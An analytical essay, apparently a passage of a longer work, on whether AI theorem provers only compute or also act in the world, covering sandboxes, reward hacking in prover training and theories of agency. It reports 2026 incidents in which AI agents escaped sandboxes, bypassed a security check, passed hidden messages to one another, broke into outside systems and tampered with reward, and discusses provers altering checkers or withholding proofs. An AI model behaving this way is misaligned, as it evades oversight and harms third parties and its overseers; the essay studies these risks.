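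A sandbox lets code run but restricts where its effects can go. The alternative is a proof language without general-purpose code, such as Metamath or Lean's export format. Someone who checks such a proof doesn't need to trust a sandbox, as long as the program reading the file treats it as data.

Comparator combines the two approaches. It sandboxes the submission while Lean builds it, and after that handles only data. When Böving described this design, one participant in the discussion said it sounded exactly like Carneiro's vision for Metamath Zero, a successor to Metamath.

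A user can also avoid relying on Comparator's sandbox by obtaining files already built elsewhere. This only moves the risk, because the code still had to run on some computer. To keep code away from everyone except the author, the prover could use tactics freely in its own container and submit only an export. The main disadvantages are that exports can be very large, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, and are much harder for people to read than Lean source.

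The two measures protect different people:

| Where the code might run | With a sandbox there | With a proof language that has no code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's shell | Effects stay in the container if the sandbox holds | No protection |
| The computer that checks the proof | Effects stay in the sandbox if it holds | Nothing in the proof to run |
| A later reader's computer | Effects stay in the sandbox if the reader uses one | Nothing in the proof to run |

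A code-free proof language doesn't protect against commands an agent runs in its shell, because those commands don't come from the proof. An agent could search for a Metamath proof by writing and running Python programs, and one of those programs could delete a file or fill the disk, even if the proof it submitted was a harmless list of labels. People who want an agent to search this way would still need to put it in a container.

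## Training and long searches on real machines

A container can limit what a finished prover does, but its developers have already run it many thousands of times on real computers to train it. This suggests another argument against the answers-only claim, because the prover affects the world before anyone has used it to prove anything.

This is literally true but doesn't prove much, because every program runs on a real computer, and supporters of the claim already set aside heat, power and time. The argument is stronger if training can also teach a prover to change the machine it runs on, which depends on how its attempts are scored.

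### How training can reinforce an effect

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which a model writes whole proofs, Lean compiles them, and the result is used as the reward. Training uses batches of 128 and 24 attempts per statement. If each batch holds 128 statements, the model writes 3,072 proofs before each weight update. One pass through the roughly 3,800 statements used to train one of the models takes about 91,000 attempts. Lean elaborates failed proofs as well as successful ones, and elaboration can run code.

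Training doesn't reinforce most of what happens during an attempt. Suppose a prover makes 24 attempts at a theorem, 6 of them pass, and 8 of the 24 leave a temporary file on the disk. By the GRPO formula given earlier, each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If 2 of the 8 attempts that left a file pass, the same rate as for the others, their advantages add up to zero, and training has no net tendency to make such files more or less common. But if the file somehow helps, so that 4 of those 8 attempts pass compared with 2 of the other 16, the sum is about +4.6, and training makes attempts that leave a file more likely.

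The file might have helped by storing a useful intermediate result or by changing what the checker reports. Training reinforces both equally because the formula contains only the scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. DeepSeek's false passes fit this definition, and so would an attempt that passed by tampering with the machine.

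Training also creates a problem for the argument that a sandbox can restore the fourth premise. That argument depends on the container's owners discarding everything except the submitted text, but in training a score also leaves the container and is used to update the weights. If an attempt alters the checker in its container and gets a false pass, the update makes similar attempts more likely in the next container and on any computer where someone later runs the finished model. The developers may delete the original container, but the change to the weights remains.

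Developers can prevent this by scoring each attempt in a separate, clean environment, so that tampering brings no reward. This is hard to do quickly, and training may need checks that take a second or less. Vamshi and Yang used the Kimina Lean Server, which its developers built for reinforcement learning and tree search. It keeps a pool of Lean processes running and sends many proofs to them, which saves the time of starting Lean for each proof. But if an attempt changed one of those processes, later attempts could inherit the change.

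### A search for an oscillator that found a radio

Long before language models, an experiment with electronic circuits showed how a search can use its physical surroundings in ways nobody planned. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a program that scored circuits and bred new ones from those that did best. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, and set the target at 25,000 times a second. The circuits had ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally provide the timing.

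The program didn't simulate the circuits. It set electronic switches to wire up each candidate, then measured the output. For any signal above 60 cycles a second, the score was roughly:

score = amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target frequency − distance from the target)

k is a constant, and the frequencies come from 20 samples taken over two thousandths of a second. The formula rewards a strong, steady signal near the target. A signal that stays at 24 kilohertz gets 24k for the second part, while one that averages 24 but varies between 20 and 25 gets only 0.8 × 24k, or 19.2k. Layzell also rewarded amplitude alone, even if the signal was just noise, because ten transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance and the search needed something to improve.

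Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough during the brief measurement to count as a good result. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

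The formula scored the signal and not its source, so a radio could do well in a search for an oscillator. This is strong evidence that a search can produce an unexpected kind of device, as well as an unexpected version of the one people wanted. It is weaker evidence that searching is acting, because the room influenced the circuit while the computers kept working as before. A prover would do something similar if it found a solution someone had left on the disk, which is different from deleting a file.

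The evolved radio doesn't refute the answers-only claim, because that claim concerns what a prover does to the world. But anyone who says that a search affects nothing except its output has to know all the channels between the search and its surroundings, and Layzell didn't know about this one until he examined the circuits. A channel can also carry effects from the search to its surroundings. If a circuit could improve its score by disturbing the measuring equipment, the same method would select circuits that did so.

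### Attempts that run and attempts that a kernel evaluates

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect a circuit. If they leave out radio waves, no simulated circuit can receive any. Even the successful oscillators were hard to reproduce in simulation. A simulation failed to oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuits.

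Provers differ in a similar way. A kernel checks a proof by rules its developers fixed in advance, none of which involve the disk or the network. Lean source is more like one of Layzell's wired-up circuits, because Lean executes it and its effects depend partly on the machine. Suppose two developers train provers on the same theorems with the same reward. If one prover writes proof terms that go straight to a kernel and the other writes Lean source, only the second can learn to use code that changes files.

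A kernel also runs on transistors, and in that sense formal evaluation is physical too, but conventional digital chips insulate the calculation from most of the physics. Bird and Layzell explain that the output of each cell in such a chip quickly settles at high or low, which lets engineers think about logic instead of exact voltages. A weak radio signal won't normally turn a rejected proof into an accepted one. Layzell had deliberately removed the usual constraints, which gave his search more to work with but made the results hard to predict and explain.

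A time limit makes the result of a proof check depend partly on the physical machine. If a checker stops after 60 seconds, the same proof may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. A prover that can only submit terms to a kernel can respond by finding proofs that are quicker to check, which its developers probably want. A prover whose attempts run as code might also gain by stopping other programs. Limiting computing steps instead of seconds would remove the incentive to do so.

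The training argument therefore applies only to provers whose attempts run as code. This includes most trained provers, because they write Lean source. The argument shows that training could reinforce an effect on the machine, but not that it has done so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

The best evidence that AI models have such effects comes from general-purpose agents. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what the model later did on a different task.

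That task was a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to submit the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

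On another problem, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these. It then trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews its whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. In a replay of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. The company has since restored limited access.

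The model put its results on GitHub in a public submission, which other people used. To do so, it had to get past a technical barrier as well as disobey instructions. Some people think the company's language was too dramatic. The Next Web's *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the writer Ed Zitron mocked "escaping sandbox" as a fancy way to say that the model ignored instructions. He has a point, since the model had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones, but his description leaves out the barrier.

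OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a separate incident that July in which OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety.

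Some of the behavior began during training, before the evaluations. In runs in May and June, agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service and to reach the internet, although OpenAI hadn't enabled either in many of those environments. In one run, OpenAI also found a growing rate of complex cheating, mainly attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code and to test the limits of tools. Training then reinforced this behavior. So models in training have changed a real system outside their own sandboxes, and training has rewarded the kind of exploration that can lead to such changes. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened later.

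*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test of the mechanism, in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. The researchers then put the model in simulated situations, where another language model produced the results of its commands. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

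The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the difference. But the researchers had selected flawed environments, and an ordinary training run contains far fewer. When Anthropic reviewed its own environments that spring, it flagged a little over 10%, and some of those had broken tasks or configuration errors instead of exploitable rewards. The experiment was also entirely simulated, so it measured what the model would try to do, not what it could achieve against real defenses.

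In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

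Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and no others of similar severity. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations from one outside partner, where a configuration error had left internet access on.

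That is fewer than one transcript in 100 million, but the rate is hard to interpret because many of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach anything. The first stage of the search also looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could easily have missed an agent that changed only the machine it was running on.

### How much of this applies to provers

None of these incidents involved theorem proving. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of a dedicated prover affecting anything outside its environment. The false passes by DeepSeek's small model affected only the checker's verdict. The models in *h1* tried to explore a file system, but nobody has reported that they changed anything there.

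This absence is some evidence that dedicated provers don't often damage shared computers, because people run them on a large scale and someone would probably have noticed. In their larger search, Vamshi and Yang made 128 attempts at each of PutnamBench's 659 problems, or 84,352 in total. Subtler effects could still go unnoticed, since a count of successful compilations wouldn't show that one attempt had left a file behind.

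Dedicated provers will probably cause less trouble than general agents, for two reasons. First, a model that learns mainly from short Lean proofs has little chance to learn how networks work or how to find weaknesses in a sandbox, while a general agent may have learned those skills in other training. Second, the most serious incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which reward models for breaking into systems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. A prover working on a theorem has much less reason to look outside its sandbox.

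But proof search, like the evaluations, can involve tasks that may be impossible, and this seems to have mattered in the evaluations. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. Anthropic now recommends that its evaluation partners first confirm that every task is solvable in principle.

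Nobody can do this for an open conjecture. Letting the prover submit a disproof helps if the conjecture is false, but both a proof and a disproof may be out of reach. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, gives agents a tool for reporting that they haven't solved a problem. The report doesn't affect the grade, but it at least gives agents a legitimate way to finish. An agent with a strong drive to score high might still keep trying.

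Small risks also add up over long searches. Suppose each command an agent runs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an unwanted effect. The chance of at least one such effect is about 0.5% over 500 commands and about 39% over 50,000. This assumes that the risk stays the same, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture started looking for weaknesses when it met an obstacle.

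### General agents that prove theorems

The 2026 incidents are relevant to automated proof search because general agents, not just dedicated provers, now do much of the leading work. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and, using a shell, settled many of the integer-sequence conjectures. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was also general-purpose. According to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), recent systems can handle competition problems and substantial formalization without anyone training a dedicated prover.

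They may not need much special machinery either. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a model the Lean file and the theorem to prove. In later rounds, the model also receives its previous attempt and feedback from the compiler or a reviewing agent.

Some dedicated provers now work inside general agents. The trained prover in *AIProver* comes with a "skill", a file of instructions that a general coding agent can follow to use it. Even if the prover can only write Lean, the agent that calls it may be able to do much more. So the presence of a dedicated prover is a poor guide to a system's risk.

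| System | Model that searches | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Leanabell-Prover-V2* | Trained to write Lean proofs | Lean, which compiles its text |
| *AutoformBench* | An agent with five kinds of tool | One writable project folder, no network |
| *AIProver* as a skill | A trained prover under a general coding agent | Whatever the coding agent can reach |
| Adamczewski's integer-sequence benchmark | General models | A shell in a container, no network |
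| OpenAI's long-running model | A general model | A sandbox that it once got past |

A model's range of skills and its access to the machine can vary independently. The agents in *AutoformBench* can edit files in one folder, run Lean, search Mathlib, compile their solution and file a report, but they have no general shell. This removes the easiest way to affect the machine, but Lean code can still start other programs, so *AutoformBench* runs every tool in its own sandbox.

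Developers have to take this precaution without the kind of assurance that a kernel gives them about proofs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a sandbox has no verifier, since it isn't meant to show that the program inside is safe. A kernel can check the proof from a general agent's long search in minutes, but to find out what else the agent did, people have to examine the record of its commands and the machines it could reach.

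## Where the line between computing and acting falls

Someone who reads the record of an agent's commands still has to decide which of them to count as acts. Suppose the agent wrote a temporary file, ran a script to look for counterexamples, deleted some notes and submitted a proof. Tests of intention don't settle the matter, because a program that intends nothing can still delete the notes. There are four other criteria:

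- By the output criterion, a system acts if it affects anything outside itself through a channel other than its answer.
- By the side-effect criterion, a system acts if it changes anything beyond returning its result, leaving aside physical by-products such as heat.
- By the selection criterion, a system acts if it produces an effect because of what that effect brings about.
- By the boundary criterion, a system acts if something that starts inside its edge changes something outside. Whether an event is an act then depends on where we draw the edge.

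### Output and side effects

The output criterion is closest to the answers-only claim, but it works only if the answer is defined exactly. A submitted Lean file can contain a program as well as a proof. If the whole file is the answer, then even submitting a file that wiped its reader's disk would count only as answering. It therefore makes sense to define the answer narrowly, as the proof term or the verdict, so that the program's effects come through another channel and count as acting.

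The side-effect criterion also covers changes that stay inside a closed environment. An agent that deletes a file inside a sealed container counts as acting under this criterion but not under the output criterion.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, draw a similar line within reinforcement learning. They divide the state of a decision process into an environment state and a thought state. An ordinary action can change the environment and earn a reward, while a thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, because thinking delays the reward. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, three thoughts before a move reduce its reward to 0.9³, or about 73%, of the original value. Thinking can still help during training, when the policy isn't yet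 optimal and does better after some thoughts than after others.

By this definition, a tactic that the search tries and drops is a thought if it changes only the proof state. A tactic that also writes a file changes both states, which the main version of the model doesn't allow. The model also assumes that the environment stays the same while the system thinks. Hanna and Corrado consider this assumption reasonable for board games but not for driving. A long proof search doesn't change the theorem, but it may delay other users on a shared server.

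The side-effect criterion also has a problem, because every search changes the computer's memory and hardly anyone wants to call that acting. We can exclude the search's own working memory, but to say which memory is its own, we have to draw a boundary between the search and the rest of the computer.

### Would the system adapt?

Running a prover can produce both heat and a doctored checker, but only the doctored checker could help explain why the prover behaves as it does. The selection criterion depends on this difference, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test for it. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

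Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A causal diagram of this has two rows:

```
mouse's rule      chance of slipping     usual place of cheese
     |                    |                       |
     v                    v                       v
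   move    ------->    position   ------->   gets the cheese?
```

The bottom row shows what happens in one trial. The move affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each item in the top row controls how the item below it behaves. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. If someone instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. We therefore add an arrow along the top row from the usual place of the cheese to the mouse's rule. We add another from the chance of slipping, because a mouse that slipped three times out of four should aim left to end up on the right. These backward arrows, which are absent from a chain of ordinary physical causes, identify the mouse as an agent.

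In a further experiment, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice if the experimenters give it cheese wherever it ends up. So its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Developers could treat a prover in the same way, replacing the move with a command, the position with the state of the checker, and the cheese with the reward. Suppose a prover begins to overwrite part of its checker during training. The developers could train it again from the same starting point, but score its proofs on a separate, clean machine. If the overwriting appears only in the original run, this is good evidence that training selected it for its effect on the score.

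Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include its training. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. The same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights stop changing after training. A prover that only picks tactics is probably like this too. A language-model agent that reads an error message and tries something else can adapt within a single session, so it may count as an agent without any retraining.

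### Goals or rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who describes it as a device gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Someone who describes it as an agent gives a goal and assumes that it pursues the goal with occasional mistakes. Orseau and his co-authors start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

probability of "agent" = how well goals predict the behavior ÷ (how well goals predict it + how well rules predict it)

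One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle went in circles or followed the walls, simple rules predicted its moves better than goal-based descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal-based descriptions made its moves about 940 times as likely as the rules did. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36.

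A system can count as an agent on this approach even if it never plans. Orseau and colleagues' example is the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A full description of its weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. "It is trying to close the open goals" seems similarly useful for predicting a learned prover, so the prover would probably count as an agent, even though it fails the test of adaptation because its weights are frozen. The program that generates every string in order would count as a device, because its rule is short and predicts its output perfectly.

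Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake the well-placed rock for an agent. The method also provides little evidence when there are very few possible behaviors, which is a serious limitation for a prover that outputs a single 0 or 1. To find out whether a prover that outputs 0 is withholding a proof, we would have to change the consequences of a 0 and see whether its verdicts changed.

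### Correct answers that steer

Selection can also operate through answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that makes predictions but has no stake in what they bring about. It gives the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the odds. Any forecast from 25% to 75% makes itself correct, so if the predictor announces a 75% chance of a rise, the chance becomes 75%. A predictor could keep the number near 10 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it was below 10 and a likely fall whenever it was above, without ever giving a wrong probability.

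Bengio and colleagues want training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favors a predictor because of what its predictions would cause. They define this through symmetries between possible futures. In the example, a predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer towards 10. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a rise when the number is 5, it must forecast a 75% chance of a fall when the number is −5, which would take the number further from 10. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is.

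A prover has similar freedom when it can choose between two valid proofs, or when nobody can distinguish a withheld proof from a failed search. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an intervention, and compare its risk of harm with the risk of staying silent. They assume that silence is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A withheld proof could be such a case if engineers needed it before they could install a safety fix.

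### Where to draw the edge

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes. In the paper, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The observer has to make a choice about each of these four conditions. If a person is holding a stick, we can include the stick in the agent or leave it out. With a learning program, we can include the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. We could even say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

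Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of their method depend on what the modeler includes. In their example, people modeling how a thermometer came to be made will identify the blueprint as the decision if they include the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, but will identify the thermometer as the decision if they leave out the blueprint. Similarly, people who model a prover without including the state of its checker will see only commands and rewards, and could mistake tampering with the checker for skill.

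Suppose an agent's command overwrites a file in its container. The command is an act if we draw the boundary around the neural network, because the file is outside it, but an internal event if we draw the boundary around the container. If we draw the boundary around a single attempt and the next agent reuses the container, the command is an act again, because the change outlasts the attempt.

We can't expect to find the right boundary by examining the machine. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, and he does his thinking outside the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and is made of the same kind of parts as it is. She can also reason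 about and change herself.

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei, who is outside his environment. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to state precisely how AIXI fails as a model of an agent like Emmy, who is part of her environment, and to prove that these failures occur.

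According to the answers-only claim, a prover is like Alexei, except that its screen shows a theorem and its controller can only submit proofs. A prover on a real computer is more like Emmy, because its weights, its copy of Lean and the record of its reward may all be files on machines like the one it runs on.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a case in which the result of a proof search depends on what the searcher does. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own source code. It looks for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5:

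1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing.
2. It therefore takes the $5 and receives $5, as the proof predicted.
3. The statement about the $10 is also true, because it begins "if the agent takes the $10". The agent doesn't, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
4. So a proof of the whole statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself.

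The agent eventually finds this proof and loses $5, even though the proof is valid. This can't happen with the Riemann hypothesis, because the prime numbers don't depend on what a prover does. But when a theorem is about the machine running the search, finding a valid proof may help make the theorem true.

### Five cases

The table applies the four criteria to five cases. The first three rows cover the steps of the search, and the last two cover the alteration and the withholding.

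| Case | Output | Side effects | Selection | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed-rule prover searches | No | No | No | No, with the edge around the program |
| A learned search tries tactics from a fixed list | No | No | Yes, but only on proof states | Only with the edge around the neural network |
| A language-model agent uses a shell in a container | No, if the container holds | Yes | Yes, if it runs commands for their results | Only with the edge inside the container |
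| A search alters its checker | Yes, if only the proof counts as the answer | Yes | Yes, if the false pass explains the change | Yes, with the checker outside the edge |
| A prover withholds a proof | No | No | Yes, if the consequences explain the silence | Yes, but so is giving any answer |

The criteria agree about a fixed-rule prover like Vampire, as long as the system's boundary is drawn around the whole program. They also largely agree that altering the checker is an act. They disagree about learned search, which picks the `induction` tactic because of the goals it produces. The search therefore selects its effect, but that effect is only on a proof state. This means the selection criterion can't distinguish an action in the reinforcement-learning sense from an action in the world.

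The selection criterion also misses accidents. If the program that enumerates strings deletes a file by chance, the user has lost the file even though nothing selected that effect. The answers-only claim is about what a prover does to the world, so the side-effect criterion fits it best, provided that we also define the boundary between the search and the world. A sensible boundary encloses whatever the user has set aside for the search, such as its own memory and a container that nobody else will use.

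Selection still matters for predicting what will happen next. A backup is probably enough protection if a deletion was a fluke, but if training rewarded it, the model is likely to do it again and may find another way when someone blocks the first.

### The argument against the answers-only claim

With these distinctions, the argument against the answers-only claim is short:

1. Proof search runs code.
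2. Code can change whatever it can reach.
3. Training favors effects that raise the reward.

Therefore, proof search can be a form of acting in the world.

By the side-effect criterion, premises 1 and 2 are enough to count proof search as acting if the code can reach something outside the edge. Premise 3 is needed only for the stronger conclusion that a prover could come to produce effects there because they are advantageous.

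**Premise 1.** A supporter of the answers-only claim could reply that running code is just how a search evaluates its candidates. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on two kinds of optimization, helps make this objection precise. In selection, as the essay uses the word, a program tries many candidates, gets a score for each, and outputs one, and only that output matters. (This sense is different from the one in "selected effect".) In control, as with a guided missile, there is only one path, and each choice affects the later ones. Proof search looks like selection, so the tactics that a prover discards seem not to matter.

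This is a good defense of a prover with a fixed list of harmless tactics, but it holds only if trying one candidate leaves the others unchanged. An agent that deletes a library file during a failed attempt has changed what its later attempts can do, so its search is partly control. According to the essay, ordinary searches also involve control, because each evaluation uses processing power that the program can't get back. Premise 1 is therefore true of every prover, but it counts against the answers-only claim only when the search can run code that its developers haven't checked.

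What code can access depends on the computer and its settings, which one could argue have nothing to do with proof search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies three components of dangerous agency, all of which must be present: affordances (the means a system has to affect things), goal-directedness and intelligence. A shell is an affordance that the computer's owner can take away. So if an agent uses a shell to delete someone's thesis, the fault seems to lie with whoever gave it the shell.

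This objection shows that proof search isn't acting in the world by its nature, but it doesn't defend the answers-only claim, which is supposed to hold in every installation. Installations also often include these affordances for mathematical reasons, such as searching for counterexamples.

We also can't establish that a prover's reach is limited just by watching it behave well. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that is supposed to print 1 forever, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If nobody can understand its code, people can only watch the output, and some programs print 1 for an extremely long time before printing 0. As programs get longer, the number of 1s we would need to see to be certain that a 0 will never come grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Real provers are unlikely to behave this way, but this worst case is a reason to restrict what they can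 reach as well as test them.

**Premise 3.** If developers score proofs with a clean, separate checker, tampering brings no reward, so training doesn't favor it. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues want for their predictor. They also prove an upper limit on the risk that remains:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, within any group that scores about equally well on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't measure them for a real system.

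The objection is right about clean scoring. But premise 3 is only that training favors effects that raise the reward, not that every training setup contains such effects. Models did learn unwanted behavior from these effects where they were available, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic training described earlier. Those models were general agents, so the evidence for dedicated provers is weaker.

Clean scoring may not fully solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a powerful search can find a solution that is itself searching for something, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may only resemble the one the original search rewarded. Evolution, for example, favored organisms that reproduced, but it produced people, who want many other things. In theory, a prover could acquire a goal that gave it a reason to change files, even if doing so had never been rewarded. For provers,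 this is much more speculative than ordinary reward hacking.

Finally, one could accept all three premises and still find the conclusion trivial, because by the same reasoning arithmetic would be a form of opening doors if someone connected a pocket calculator to a door lock. But the door opens because of the calculator's answer. When a prover overwrites a file during a search, the file changes whether or not the prover finds a proof, and checking the proof wouldn't undo the change.

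### When everything counts as acting

Critics of the answers-only claim can also define acting too broadly. If any physical change counted as acting, every calculator would act. If having a goal were enough, almost everything would qualify. Abel and colleagues point out that we could describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A criterion that counts every computation as an act doesn't help someone decide which prover needs a container.

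The word "agent" has had a similar problem for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term was widely used but that attempts to produce a single accepted definition had failed. They distinguished a weak notion, which required properties such as autonomy and responsiveness to the environment, from a stronger one that also included beliefs and intentions.

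A classification can depend on a frame and still be informative. A car's speed is relative, but once we agree to measure it against the road, a driver can't avoid a speeding fine by choosing another frame. Likewise, once a user has said what belongs to the search, whether the search changed anything else is a question of fact, and no one can move the edge afterward to get the result they want.

We can then test whether a search acted in the world by supposing that the same people had received the same answer at the same moment from a lucky guess. If anything outside the edge would have been different, apart from by-products that nobody can use, the search acted.

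When Vampire finds a proof, its search changes nothing else, so it is only computing. The same is true of a learned search whose tactics affect only proof states, and of an agent in a container that its owners delete. If the agent instead works on someone's laptop and leaves behind an altered copy of Mathlib, it has changed the laptop, so its search is acting. If it alters a checker that other people use, the checker might accept their next false proof, which it would otherwise have rejected.

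The test also separates searching from training. During training, an attempt can change the weights that later searches use. If the edge encloses only that attempt, this change affects the world outside it, but if the edge encloses the whole training run, the change is internal until someone uses the finished model.

When a prover withholds a proof, by contrast, the search does not act. A lucky guess would have delivered the same 0, and the outside world would have been the same. Any steering was in the answer. Supporters of the answers-only claim can cite this case, but it makes the claim less reassuring, since a prover that only answers could still influence which theorems people come to know.
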